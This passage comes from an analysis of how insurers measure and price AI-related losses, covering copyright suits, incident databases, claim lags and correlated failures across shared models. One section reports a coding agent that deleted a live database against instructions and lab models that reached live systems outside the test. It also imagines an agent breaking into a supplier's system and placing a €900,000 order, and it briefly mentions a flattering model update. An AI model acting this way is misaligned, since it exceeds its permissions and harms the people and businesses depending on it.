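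To reach that result, the court compared the exclusion with the rest of the policy, found that a literal reading would cancel cover the policy promised elsewhere, and resolved the doubt in the policyholder's favour. It decided nothing specific to AI. Future disputes may well depend on similar points. Policyholder Pulse makes the same kind of argument for reading even an "absolute" AI exclusion narrowly.

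### Copyright suits against AI developers

Copyright produces the largest sums so far. Hinton reports that artists and media companies had filed 115 intellectual property suits against AI developers by the middle of 2026. That is close to the 113 US copyright suits that the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted on 23 May (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2026). The blog had counted 85 US suits in February, plus 27 in other countries (*Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos*, 2026). Its US count reached 139 by 31 August (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, 2026), so copyright owners were filing about two new US suits a week.

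The defendants now include companies that few underwriters would think of as AI developers, such as the social media company Snap and the financial data company Bloomberg. An insurer that avoids OpenAI and Anthropic can still have policyholders facing copyright suits of this type.

The number of suits is a poor guide to their cost. *Bartz v. Anthropic* alone covers more than 482,000 books. AP (2026) reported that in July 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calls it the largest copyright settlement in US history. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. Some record companies have also settled with the music generators Suno and Udio, without publishing the sums.

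The Anthropic case is a poor guide to the other suits, because its cost came from piracy. The original judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly obtained millions of them from pirate websites. Other judges have reasoned differently. Contreras (2026) lists one decision against Ross, a legal research company that had trained its system on a competitor's material, with an appeal pending. In another, a judge thought training would usually infringe copyright but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had argued badly. An insurer setting a reserve for one of the 139 suits would have to allow for anything from a dismissal to a ruinous settlement.

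There is no public sign that insurers paid any of the $1.5 billion, and there are several reasons to doubt that they paid much. Abrams (2025) notes that D&O policies often exclude intellectual property disputes. General liability policies typically cover copyright infringement only in a company's advertising. Media and technology policies can cover more of it, and specialised intellectual property insurance exists for this purpose, as *Insuring Intellectual Property* (Levine, Fehling and colleagues, 2026) explains. But insurers commonly exclude infringement that the policyholder committed knowingly, and a judge's finding about pirate websites would give them a strong argument.

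The available limits are also small compared with the claims. Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money for future settlements. They wrote that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. Insurers may therefore have covered little of the biggest AI liability so far.

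### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An AI agent can do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised new safeguards. Hinton adds that Allianz's report mentions laboratory tests in which models reached live systems outside the test environment.

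Who pays depends on whose loss it is. Suppose Tarnwick asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices. Instead of reading the public price lists, the agent enters a supplier's private system, corrupts its order records and then places a €900,000 order for steel that Tarnwick doesn't need.

| Loss | Insurance to try first | Probable dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has to restore its records | The supplier's own cyber policy | Very little, since something entered its system without permission |
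| The supplier sues Tarnwick | Tarnwick's cyber or general liability policy | Whether damaged data counts as property, and whether Tarnwick acted deliberately |
| The supplier or Tarnwick sues the agent's developer | The developer's professional liability policy | Whether the agent was faulty or Tarnwick gave it too much access |
| Tarnwick has €900,000 of unwanted steel | Possibly none | No criminal took anything, and Tarnwick still owns the steel |

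The supplier is in the best position because its cyber insurer can pay for the restoration at once and try to recover the money from Tarnwick or the developer later. If the agent had escaped during a developer's own test, there would be no deployer to share the blame, so the insurer would pursue the developer alone.

Tarnwick's position depends partly on intent. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder meant to cause, and breaking into a computer system is normally a crime. But an agent isn't a policyholder or an employee, and nobody at Tarnwick wanted it to enter the supplier's system, so Tarnwick should have a good argument that this was an accident. Its insurer could reply, using the reasoning of the Meta ruling, that Tarnwick deliberately gave the agent broad powers and that trouble was foreseeable. Each publicised incident strengthens that reply, because it becomes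 harder for a company to say it didn't expect an agent to exceed its instructions.

The last row may surprise companies most. Crime policies cover theft by employees, whom they usually define as people, and fraud by outsiders. Overspending by an AI agent fits neither category. A cyber insurer might pay to repair corrupted data but not for a bad purchase, which looks more like an ordinary business mistake. Some developers have begun to buy cover for their agents' mistakes. ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents, has a policy that covers their hallucinations and unauthorised actions, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

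Claims over agents should be easier to identify than the claim over Tarnwick's warehouse, where the only evidence was a conversation in a planner's private account. Business agents often keep a log of each instruction and action, which an adjuster can use to see whether the agent disobeyed Tarnwick or followed a careless instruction. However, liability claims can arrive years after the event, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days may no longer have that evidence.

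## How strong is the evidence that the hidden part is large?

Allianz's argument has five steps:

1. Insurers have confirmed few AI claims.
2. Their records often miss AI's part in a loss.
3. The true number of AI claims is therefore higher.
4. The exposure is therefore large.
5. A wave of AI claims is coming.

Few AI claims have been confirmed, but claims handlers have many chances to miss AI's part in a loss, so the true number is almost certainly higher. An insurer that has confirmed 6 AI claims among 1,000 can have wrongly counted at most 6, but it could have missed AI in any of the other 994.

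A higher number of AI claims could mean 7 or 700, and the extra claims may be cheap. In the invented example, re-reading the claims files raised the number of AI claims tenfold but their total cost by only 14%.

None of this shows that the exposure is large. An insurer can have thousands of mislabelled phishing claims whose cost its premiums already reflect, while another with no AI claims insures the AI brakes on 5,000 Tarnwick trucks. If exposure means the most an insurer could have to pay, it is large for almost any risk. An insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a €10 million limit, could in theory pay €100 billion for AI losses, and the same is true of ransomware. To show that AI is a serious problem, Allianz needs evidence of how likely the losses are, how much they would cost and when they would arrive.

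Other insurers and brokers have published little evidence on how large the hidden part is. The broker Gallagher surveyed businesses and insurance professionals around the world. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports that one in five insurance respondents had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year, and that insurance fully covered just over half of these losses. Clients therefore bear part of the cost themselves, and insurers' records would not show that part.

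However, the survey is a poor guide to how often AI losses occur, because an insurance professional may deal with many clients. If each respondent had 50 clients, and each respondent who reported a loss had one affected client, one client in 250 would be affected. The industry also doesn't yet agree on where to look for AI losses. Gallagher's list of the lines most likely to face AI claims leaves out D&O insurance, which Allianz calls one of the most visible areas for AI losses.

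### Second among fears, outside the top 20 in claims

AI rose from tenth place to second in the Allianz Risk Barometer 2026, the insurer's annual survey of business risks. Yet in the press release that LiveNews.co.nz reprinted, Allianz acknowledges that current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz treats this gap as a reason to look harder for AI claims, but it may also mean that executives are more worried than their losses justify.

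The Barometer doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Allianz asked more than 3,000 people in nearly 100 countries, including its customers, brokers, and its own underwriters and claims staff, to name up to three risks they considered most important for an industry they knew well. The ranking therefore shows how many people put AI in their top three, not how much they expect it to cost. An executive may name AI because an expensive project could fail or a competitor could use AI better, and a company's ordinary insurance covers neither.

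Allianz has also explained AI's rise in different ways. In January it linked AI's position to faster adoption, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cyber remains top business risk but AI is rising faster* (2026). In November it said that even a small error rate can produce many critical problems, and that this "explains" the jump. Respondents may have ranked AI higher for either of these reasons or for neither.

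AI's absence from the top 20 isn't strong evidence against Allianz, either, because such lists mostly contain causes like fire, storms and faulty workmanship. If an AI system overcharges a battery and burns down a warehouse, the insurer will probably record the cause as fire.

Suppose an insurer pays €5 billion in claims a year, including €4 million for confirmed AI losses and €40 million for the twentieth-largest cause of loss. AI would draw level and reach the list if the insurer had recorded another €36 million of AI losses under other labels, which would mean nine-tenths of AI losses were hidden. Michael Daum's iceberg metaphor, taken literally, implies the same ratio, since roughly nine-tenths of an iceberg's mass is under water.

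That €36 million is nine times the confirmed losses but only 0.7% of everything the insurer pays. Hidden AI losses could therefore be very large compared with confirmed ones and still make little difference to the insurer. Allianz's evidence is much better suited to showing that hidden losses are very large compared with confirmed ones than to showing how much they matter to the insurer.

### What do the MIT counts measure?

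To show that AI incidents are increasing, Allianz cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which reports 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. That is a 153% increase over two years, though annual growth slowed from 72% to 48%.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive, and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity of harm, according to its *How is AI harming us?* Members of the public and experts submit the reports voluntarily. Many incidents have several reports, so the archive's 5,499 reports in March 2026 covered 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

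*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An event can count even if it cost nobody money and nobody has proved that AI was responsible. The dpa story in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *KI-bedingte Schäden wachsen rasant*, describes the 453 incidents as cases of AI damage, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

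The annual count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the database:

incidents recorded = AI use × harm per use × share recorded

The count for 2025 was about 2.5 times the count for 2023. In a made-up example, if AI use had doubled and the share of harms recorded had risen by a quarter, those two changes would explain the whole increase (2 × 1.25 = 2.5), even if AI had become no more harmful per use. An insurer would still have reason to worry about the doubling in use, because it would double losses at the same rate of harm. The rise in recording would only reveal harm of a kind that had previously gone unreported.

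Nobody appears to have measured the share of incidents recorded, but the number of reports per incident hints that it has risen. In late 2022 the database had more than 2,000 reports on more than 300 incidents, or between six and seven reports each. Incidents added since average a little over three reports. This could mean that the database now picks up less prominent events, although older incidents have also had longer to attract reports. McGregor and colleagues note that each new incident takes an editor's time, so the count may also depend on how much time the editors have.

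*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to reach a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was at fault, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who will report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and meet its definition. Tarnwick's badly planned warehouse would fail at the second filter, because the importer saw a faulty layout but knew nothing about the chatbot.

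The incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who has the resources to complain. A commercial dispute that two companies settle in private has almost none of these features. Other gaps affect businesses in particular. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that employees may conceal unauthorised use of AI, and that databases of single events tend to miss harm that builds up gradually. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told TIME that all the reporting worldwide covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

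So the database almost certainly misses many business losses, as Allianz would expect. But its growth is a poor guide to insurance claims, because most of the incidents it records are not the kind that lead to a claim on a company's policy.

The types of incidents are more informative than the total number. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Since 2021, the proportion that somebody caused intentionally has risen every year, while the proportion caused by an AI system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. The Initiative also found a steady rise in the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

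Much of the growth therefore seems to come from people misusing AI. When the victim is a company, these losses would mostly fall under crime and cyber policies. Growth in misuse gives limited support to Allianz's other argument, that AI's built-in errors will produce a wave of claims. The number of errors may still be rising. For example, if errors had fallen from 40% of the 179 incidents in 2023 to 25% of the 453 in 2025, their number would have risen from about 72 to 113.

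These proportions depend on how the language model sorts the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model agrees with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the pilot check in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only ten incidents, so small changes in the mix may not be real. Sorting errors affect the annual totals less, because the incidents come from the database whichever category the model chooses.

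The total depends heavily on how incidents are collected. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a mostly automated tracker that was adding about 330 incident reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that rate, it would add nearly 4,000 a year, about nine times the MIT figure for 2025. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says language models pick out the incidents from news events about AI. Neither total measures how much harm AI does, and an insurer couldn't estimate its losses by multiplying either one by an average claim.

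### Is it $100 million each, or altogether?

Allianz's only public figure for what AI claims could cost the insurance industry is an estimate of about $100 million. Hinton and Netzwoche both take the estimate to apply to each vehicle accident or shareholder suit of the kind Allianz describes. Netzwoche adds that it refers to possible scenarios, not confirmed losses.

The $100 million figure is more plausibly the loss per case than the total for all cases. Insurers often share the cover for a large company, so the press release's "total" industry loss could mean what all of them pay for one lawsuit. A total of $100 million for every such case would also be oddly low, because two average US securities settlements would exceed it and Allianz counts 22 AI-related suits in the first eight months of 2026.

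Neither reading helps show that hidden losses are large, because AI's role is visible in these cases. Even under the larger reading, a big insurer could manage the loss. A $100 million claim paid entirely by Allianz would be well under 1% of its reported 2025 operating profit of €17.4 billion. A serious problem would require many such claims, and Allianz doesn't estimate how many to expect.

### From an error to a claim

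The case for a future wave relies heavily on error rates, but most errors never become claims. Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions and gets 0.1% of them wrong. With invented rates at each stage, the 1,000 errors might shrink like this:

| What has to happen | Share that continues | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a wrong decision | – | 1,000 |
| Nobody catches it in time | 60% | 600 |
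| It costs somebody money | 10% | 60 |
| The loss exceeds the deductible | 10% | 6 |
| A policy covers the loss | Two-thirds | 4 |
| The company reports it and claims | Half | 2 |

Two claims per million decisions could still be a lot for an insurer whose customers make billions of decisions. But the forecast depends on every rate in the table, not just the error rate. If the company dismissed the employees who check the AI's work, nobody would catch its errors, and claims would rise by two-thirds without any change in the AI.

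If the errors happen independently, the company will make close to 1,000 a year. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32, so the total would fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. A company can budget for a cost that steady, as shops do for breakages, and has little need to insure it.

A system with the same average error rate could instead make all its mistakes together. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bad update makes every decision wrong, and that the system makes no errors on other days. One million decisions a year is about 2,740 a day. The company would see no errors in about seven years out of ten, and in most of the other years it would have a single day with 2,740 errors.

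The insurer's payment changes too. If each error costs €300, the 1,000 independent errors cost €300,000 in total, but each is far below a €250,000 deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. The bad update costs €822,000. Many policies treat losses with a common cause as one claim with one deductible, and under such a policy the insurer would pay €572,000.

Allianz's argument is therefore much stronger for repeated errors than for scattered ones. Hinton describes the danger as thousands of incidents "at the same time", which fits the bad update. To forecast claims from such an update, an insurer would need to know how often updates go wrong and how quickly companies notice. The 0.1% figure, which is the same for both systems, doesn't provide either.

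### Does the label matter if the insurer has already paid?

Relabelling a paid claim doesn't change the insurer's results. Next year's premiums reflect the loss whatever its label, because insurers base premiums largely on past claims. If AI's share of losses stayed constant and all customers faced the same risk, a missing label would do little harm.

Allianz's group results limit how alarming the hidden claims can be. On 11 November 2026, eight days before Allianz Commercial's warning, its parent group announced a record operating profit of €14.1 billion for the first nine months of the year and raised its forecast. That result already included any mislabelled AI losses the group had paid or set aside money for. It also included life insurance and asset management, so a bad year in one line of corporate insurance could easily go unnoticed. Still, it is hard to argue that paid AI losses have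 seriously damaged Allianz as a whole.

The label becomes valuable when AI losses and other losses move in different directions. In this invented example, an insurer's cyber claims cost €100 million for three years in a row:

| Year | AI losses | Other losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €10 million | €90 million | €100 million |
| 2025 | €20 million | €80 million | €100 million |
| 2026 | €40 million | €60 million | €100 million |
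| 2027, if AI losses double again | €80 million | €45 million | €125 million |

An insurer that sees only the last column would forecast another €100 million for 2027 and charge €25 million too little. If it tracked the AI losses separately, it could at least consider whether they will double again. They might not, and an insurer that assumed they would could lose customers by raising prices unnecessarily.

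A missing label can also distort prices between customers. Suppose two companies are the same size, but one uses AI heavily and causes an average of €150,000 of claims a year, while the other causes €50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart prices each policy for €100,000 of claims. A competitor that can will offer the safer company a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the riskier company at a loss.

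Policy wording presents a similar problem, because an underwriter who doesn't know how much AI losses cost can't calculate what an AI exclusion would save or what to charge for explicit AI cover. These are good reasons for Allianz to build its cause-of-loss framework, even if the hidden losses turn out to be small.

### How long should the lag be?

Allianz gives no length for the delay it expects between adoption and losses. The effect can be large when adoption is growing fast. Suppose the harm done in 2024 eventually leads to 100 claims, the harm in 2025 to 200 and the harm in 2026 to 400. One-tenth of the claims arrive in the year of the harm, three-tenths in the next year and the rest in the year after that:

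| Year of the harm | Claims in 2024 | Claims in 2025 | Claims in 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 2025 | – | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 2026 | – | – | 40 | 360 |

By the end of 2026 the insurer has received 220 claims, less than a third of the total, and another 480 are on the way.

An insurer facing less than a third of the risk and no delay could also have received 220 claims by then, but the rows of its table would look different. If claims over harm from 2024 keep arriving in 2025 and 2026, there is a delay the insurer can measure. Actuaries routinely use tables like this to set reserves. Allianz could make its forecast much more convincing by publishing such a table for AI claims, even if it covered only confirmed ones.

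The lag also varies between lines of business. A defective product may injure someone years after its sale, and a lawsuit takes longer still, but companies usually discover ransomware within days and fraudulent payments within weeks. Criminals have had capable public chatbots since late 2022, so the lag can't explain why AI's effect on cyber claims isn't more obvious.

This is a problem for Allianz, because the grey area where AI involvement can't be proved seems largest in cyber. Cyber totals include AI losses even when they aren't labelled as such, yet the severity of Allianz Commercial's cyber claims fell by half in early 2025, perhaps because of better defences. The "hidden" argument suits cyber and crime policies, whose claims may already include many unlabelled AI losses, while the "lag" argument is a better fit for product liability, where a wave of losses could still be to come.

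Past cases don't show how large the losses from AI will be. Asbestos is the example insurers fear most. They sold liability policies to companies that made or used it, and claims over the resulting illnesses arrived for decades afterwards. The rating agency AM Best has estimated the eventual cost to US insurers at about $100 billion. But in the late 1990s insurers prepared for many claims over the millennium bug, which many people expected to make computers fail on 1 January 2000, and very little happened. Companies had spent heavily on repairs beforehand, so the warnings may have helped to prevent the losses.

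### Allianz's interests, and the losses that AI prevents

A sceptic would point out that Allianz Commercial sells insurance and so makes money from worried companies. Michael Bruch, who warns in the report that a problem with one model could spread worldwide, heads its risk consulting advisory services. Concern about AI can also make customers more willing to accept higher premiums or new exclusions.

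Allianz has an answer to this, because it pays claims as well as selling policies. If it underestimates the risk from AI, it loses money, and if it overestimates the risk, a competitor can take its customers by charging less. It has also published facts that weaken its case, including AI's absence from the top 20 and the "relatively calm" claims picture.

That answer is fairly convincing against the accusation that Allianz invented the risk, but less so against the accusation that it chose the most worrying interpretation. Allianz loses nothing by putting a strong quotation in a press release, but it would lose customers if it set premiums too high. Prices and reserves would therefore be better evidence of what it believes. Neither the July article nor the November press release gives a price change or a total reserve for AI.

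The warning also concentrates on losses that AI adds. AI prevents some losses too, and these are even harder to find in claims records because a prevented crash produces no claim. Savings from AI-based detection of cyber attacks are one example, and driver-assistance systems are another. Allianz's own research and claims analysis indicate that the newer systems have significantly reduced the frequency of motor liability claims. The same broad type of technology is at issue in the truck crash that Allianz uses to illustrate a direct AI loss.

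To estimate the net effect, an insurer would have to compare similar vehicles with and without such a system. Allianz evidently has the data to make roughly this comparison for cars. It would be much harder for office software, because companies that differ in their use of AI usually differ in many other ways.

Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce liability losses from robotaxis in US courts. A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award, and a jury may be harsher on a technology company than on a driver who made an ordinary mistake. If crashes fell from 1,000 to 400 but the average payment rose from $100,000 to $300,000, insurers' total payments would rise from $100 million to $120 million. An insurer that based its premiums only on the number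 of crashes would cut them while its costs rose.

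## Could one AI failure produce claims on many policies at once?

An insurer that underestimates the average cost of AI losses can raise its prices the next year. But if thousands of policyholders claim over the same failure in the same week, the insurer may run out of money before it can raise prices. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this danger of one cause leading to many claims, often on different policies.

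### Why a shared cause costs so much more

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs the insurer €1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1% × €1 million, or €10 million a year.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that leads to a €1 million claim. If the failures are independent, about ten firms have one each year. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1 firms, so in most years the insurer pays within about €3 million of the expected €10 million. If instead every firm uses the same model, and a fault in it hits them all once in a hundred years, the expected loss is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other.

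Insurers have to hold capital for bad years. European rules require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If investors want 8% a year on the capital that covers losses above the expected €10 million, the two portfolios need very different premiums, even before the insurer's running costs:

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | €10 million | €10 million |
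| Loss in most years | €7 million to €13 million | Nothing |
| One-in-200-year loss | About €19 million | €1 billion |
| Yearly cost of capital | €0.7 million | €79 million |
| Premium per firm | About €10,700 | About €89,200 |

Few firms would pay €89,200 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing €1 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts that if rare, very large losses dominate, insurance for AI agents will become unaffordable and the market will stay small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, led the work.

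Real portfolios lie between these extremes. The correlation between any two firms' failures, ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. For n firms that each have a probability p of a failure, the standard deviation of the number of failures is the square root of n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. Even if ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation for the 1,000 firms rises from 3.1 to 10.4. At that correlation, when one firm has a failure, the chance of any other firm having one that year rises only from 1% to about 2%.

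Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem either. Increasing the number of firms from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to 10% if the firms are independent, but only from 104% to 100% if the correlation between them is 0.01.

Past claims give almost no warning of a shared cause. The insurer whose 1,000 firms all use one model has a 90% chance of going ten years without an AI claim. If that happened, the risk would look close to zero from its records, even if it had labelled every claim correctly.

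### What could link the losses?

The obvious link is a model that many companies use, but there are others:

| What the companies share | How it could lead to many claims | Would a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | A bad update gives every user wrong answers | Yes, if the company notices the fault in time |
| An application built on a model | A flaw in a popular sales tool exposes its customers' data | Not for data that has already leaked |
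| A cloud provider or data centre | An outage stops many AI services, including competing ones | Only if the second supplier runs its service elsewhere |
| Training data | Several developers train on the same false or sabotaged data | Perhaps not |
| A technical standard | A malicious instruction spreads from one company's AI agent to another's | Perhaps not |
| The law | A court makes companies liable for a common use of AI | No |

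According to Trout and colleagues, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of the market for the models that AI applications run on. Three cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) supply roughly 60% of the underlying cloud services.

These shares show that claims could accumulate, but a fault at one developer wouldn't reach 80% of users. If the three developers were the same size, it would reach about 27%, or fewer if it affected only one of that developer's models. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same three developers. An insurer therefore can't apply the 80% to its own customers, who may all be in an industry that prefers one supplier.

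Models sometimes change for everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The change involved no attack or outage, so a company that monitored only for outages would not have detected it.

AI agents could also trigger each other's actions. Suppose hundreds of companies use purchasing agents that buy steel early when its price rises. One large order raises the price, the other agents buy in response, and the price rises further, even though each agent is doing what its owner asked. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes in a similar way. Trout and colleagues say such behaviour among AI agents has so far not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. They expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study it full-time.

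### Different suppliers, same mistake

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of these links on 23 November 2026, four days after Allianz Commercial's warning. The study's main finding, according to the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that the study distinguishes between concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, design or decision rules, even though no common supplier has had a problem.

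Correlation is harder for an insurer to notice. If Tarnwick's planning tool and a competitor's tool come from different developers but were trained on the same outdated safety manual, both may design aisles that are too narrow. Customers would complain to each company separately, perhaps months apart. Nobody would announce an outage, and the insurer might discover the link only after paying several claims.

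The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September 2026. They sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The first zone contains limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once. The third contains losses where it is unclear how the AI reached its decision or who is liable. The fourth contains systemic losses whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance.

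Interviews can identify what might go wrong, but not how likely it is. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure the frequency or cost of systemic failures, and Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the study gives no failure probabilities for the four zones. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees work for one insurer, so they may share assumptions.

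Some experimental evidence suggests that different AI models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Test questions aren't business decisions, but the result makes it harder to assume that a second supplier's model will catch the first one's mistakes.

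### How firm is the $100 billion?

Several insurance brokers have given similar warnings. Ten days before the Zurich study, Aon warned that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to new systemic risks, including failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026). Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, had published a paper on the subject on 24 March (Mixides, 2026).

Gallagher Re compares AI failures with natural disasters. A hurricane strikes one region for a few days, so an insurer can limit its losses by selling policies elsewhere. Bolivar explains in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once. An insurer that spread its business between German factories and Australian law firms could still face claims from both if they used the same model.

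The largest figure comes from AIUC. Trout and colleagues write that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars. They put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $16 billion a year, so the direct damage alone would equal more than six years of premiums.

Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the $100 billion is a scenario, not a forecast. Trout and colleagues assume a disaster of roughly that size, partly by analogy with scenarios for large cyber attacks, and consider what might follow. They don't calculate the figure from the number of companies affected and the loss at each. They also don't give the disaster's probability, which an insurer would need to set a price. A $100 billion loss once in 100 years averages $1 billion a year, while the same loss once in 1,000 years averages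 $100 million a year.

The trillions depend on how people respond. In the scenario, insurers withdraw AI cover, companies stop using AI and investors sell their shares. Trout and colleagues compare this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers excluded terrorism, and airlines and builders couldn't get the insurance their lenders required. This chain of events is plausible, but each step adds uncertainty, and governments could interrupt it as the US government did after the attacks.

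The market shares are the firmest numbers in these warnings because they describe current conditions. The claims about simultaneous failure rest mainly on reasoning, interviews and scenarios. Cueto also cites research by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, which found that Fortune 100 companies now report 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. That figure measures how companies describe their risks, though, and AI is only one of the reasons given for the increase.

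The warnings also aren't fully independent of each other. Three Aon employees co-wrote the AIUC work, including Kevin Kalinich, who spoke of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses to Rosanes's publication or its sources. Gallagher Re wrote its paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a specialist in AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry regard AIUC's warnings as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. That is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't disprove that one shared failure could lead to claims on many policies.

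### An exposure nobody can add up

An insurer can't limit its losses from one AI model until it knows which policyholders depend on that model. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes the current situation as "unmodelled risk concentrated around a small number of AI model providers". Missing labels on past claims make this worse, because a claim is one of the few chances an insurer has to learn what AI a customer uses.

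In this invented example, an insurer tries to find its exposure to a single model:

| Line of business | Limit per policy | Policies known to depend on the model | Policies that really do | Known exposure | Real exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | €5 million | 150 | 250 | €750 million | €1,250 million |
| Professional liability | €4 million | 20 | 200 | €80 million | €800 million |
| Product liability | €10 million | 0 | 50 | €0 | €500 million |
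| D&O | €10 million | 10 | 100 | €100 million | €1,000 million |
| Total | | 180 | 600 | €930 million | €3,550 million |

No failure would make the insurer pay every limit in full. But if a bad update led to claims worth 4% of those limits, the insurer would lose €142 million when it had expected to lose €37 million. If its board had capped the risk from any one event at €100 million, the insurer would have exceeded that cap without knowing it.

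The insurer may also fail to collect on its own insurance. Insurers buy cover from other companies, called reinsurers, and one common type pays when losses from a single event exceed a threshold. Suppose this insurer has cover for up to €100 million of losses above the first €50 million. If it can prove that all €142 million came from the bad update, its reinsurers pay €92 million. If it can connect only €37 million to the update, because handlers recorded the other claims as "design error" or "negligent advice", the losses are below the threshold and they pay nothing.

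To prove the connection, the insurer would need the model's name, its version and the date of the error, not just a label of "AI". Allianz's four categories record what part AI played in a loss, not which model was involved. CyberCube's grid can show which policies might pay for a type of failure, but the insurer still has to find out which customers share a supplier.

That is hard even for the customers. Tarnwick may know that it buys scheduling software from a small company in Leeds, but not that the software sends every request to an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. The Zurich researchers therefore recommend that companies map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers. An insurer could ask for that map when it sells the policy, but the map would need updating whenever a supplier changed models.

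### Why the claims might stay manageable

The portfolio in which every firm loses €1 million at once is an extreme case. Companies use the same model for different work, so a fault that ruins warehouse layouts may not affect a firm that uses the model to summarise meetings. If only 300 of the 1,000 firms use the model for work that could lead to a claim, and half of those notice the fault or switch models in time, the event costs €150 million instead of €1 billion. That is still 15 times the expected yearly loss, but many insurers could survive it.

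Trout and colleagues give technical reasons for some optimism. Developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model as a backup. Developers also replace their technology often, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause damage. Security researchers found most of the serious vulnerabilities known so far and reported them before criminals could exploit them on a large scale.

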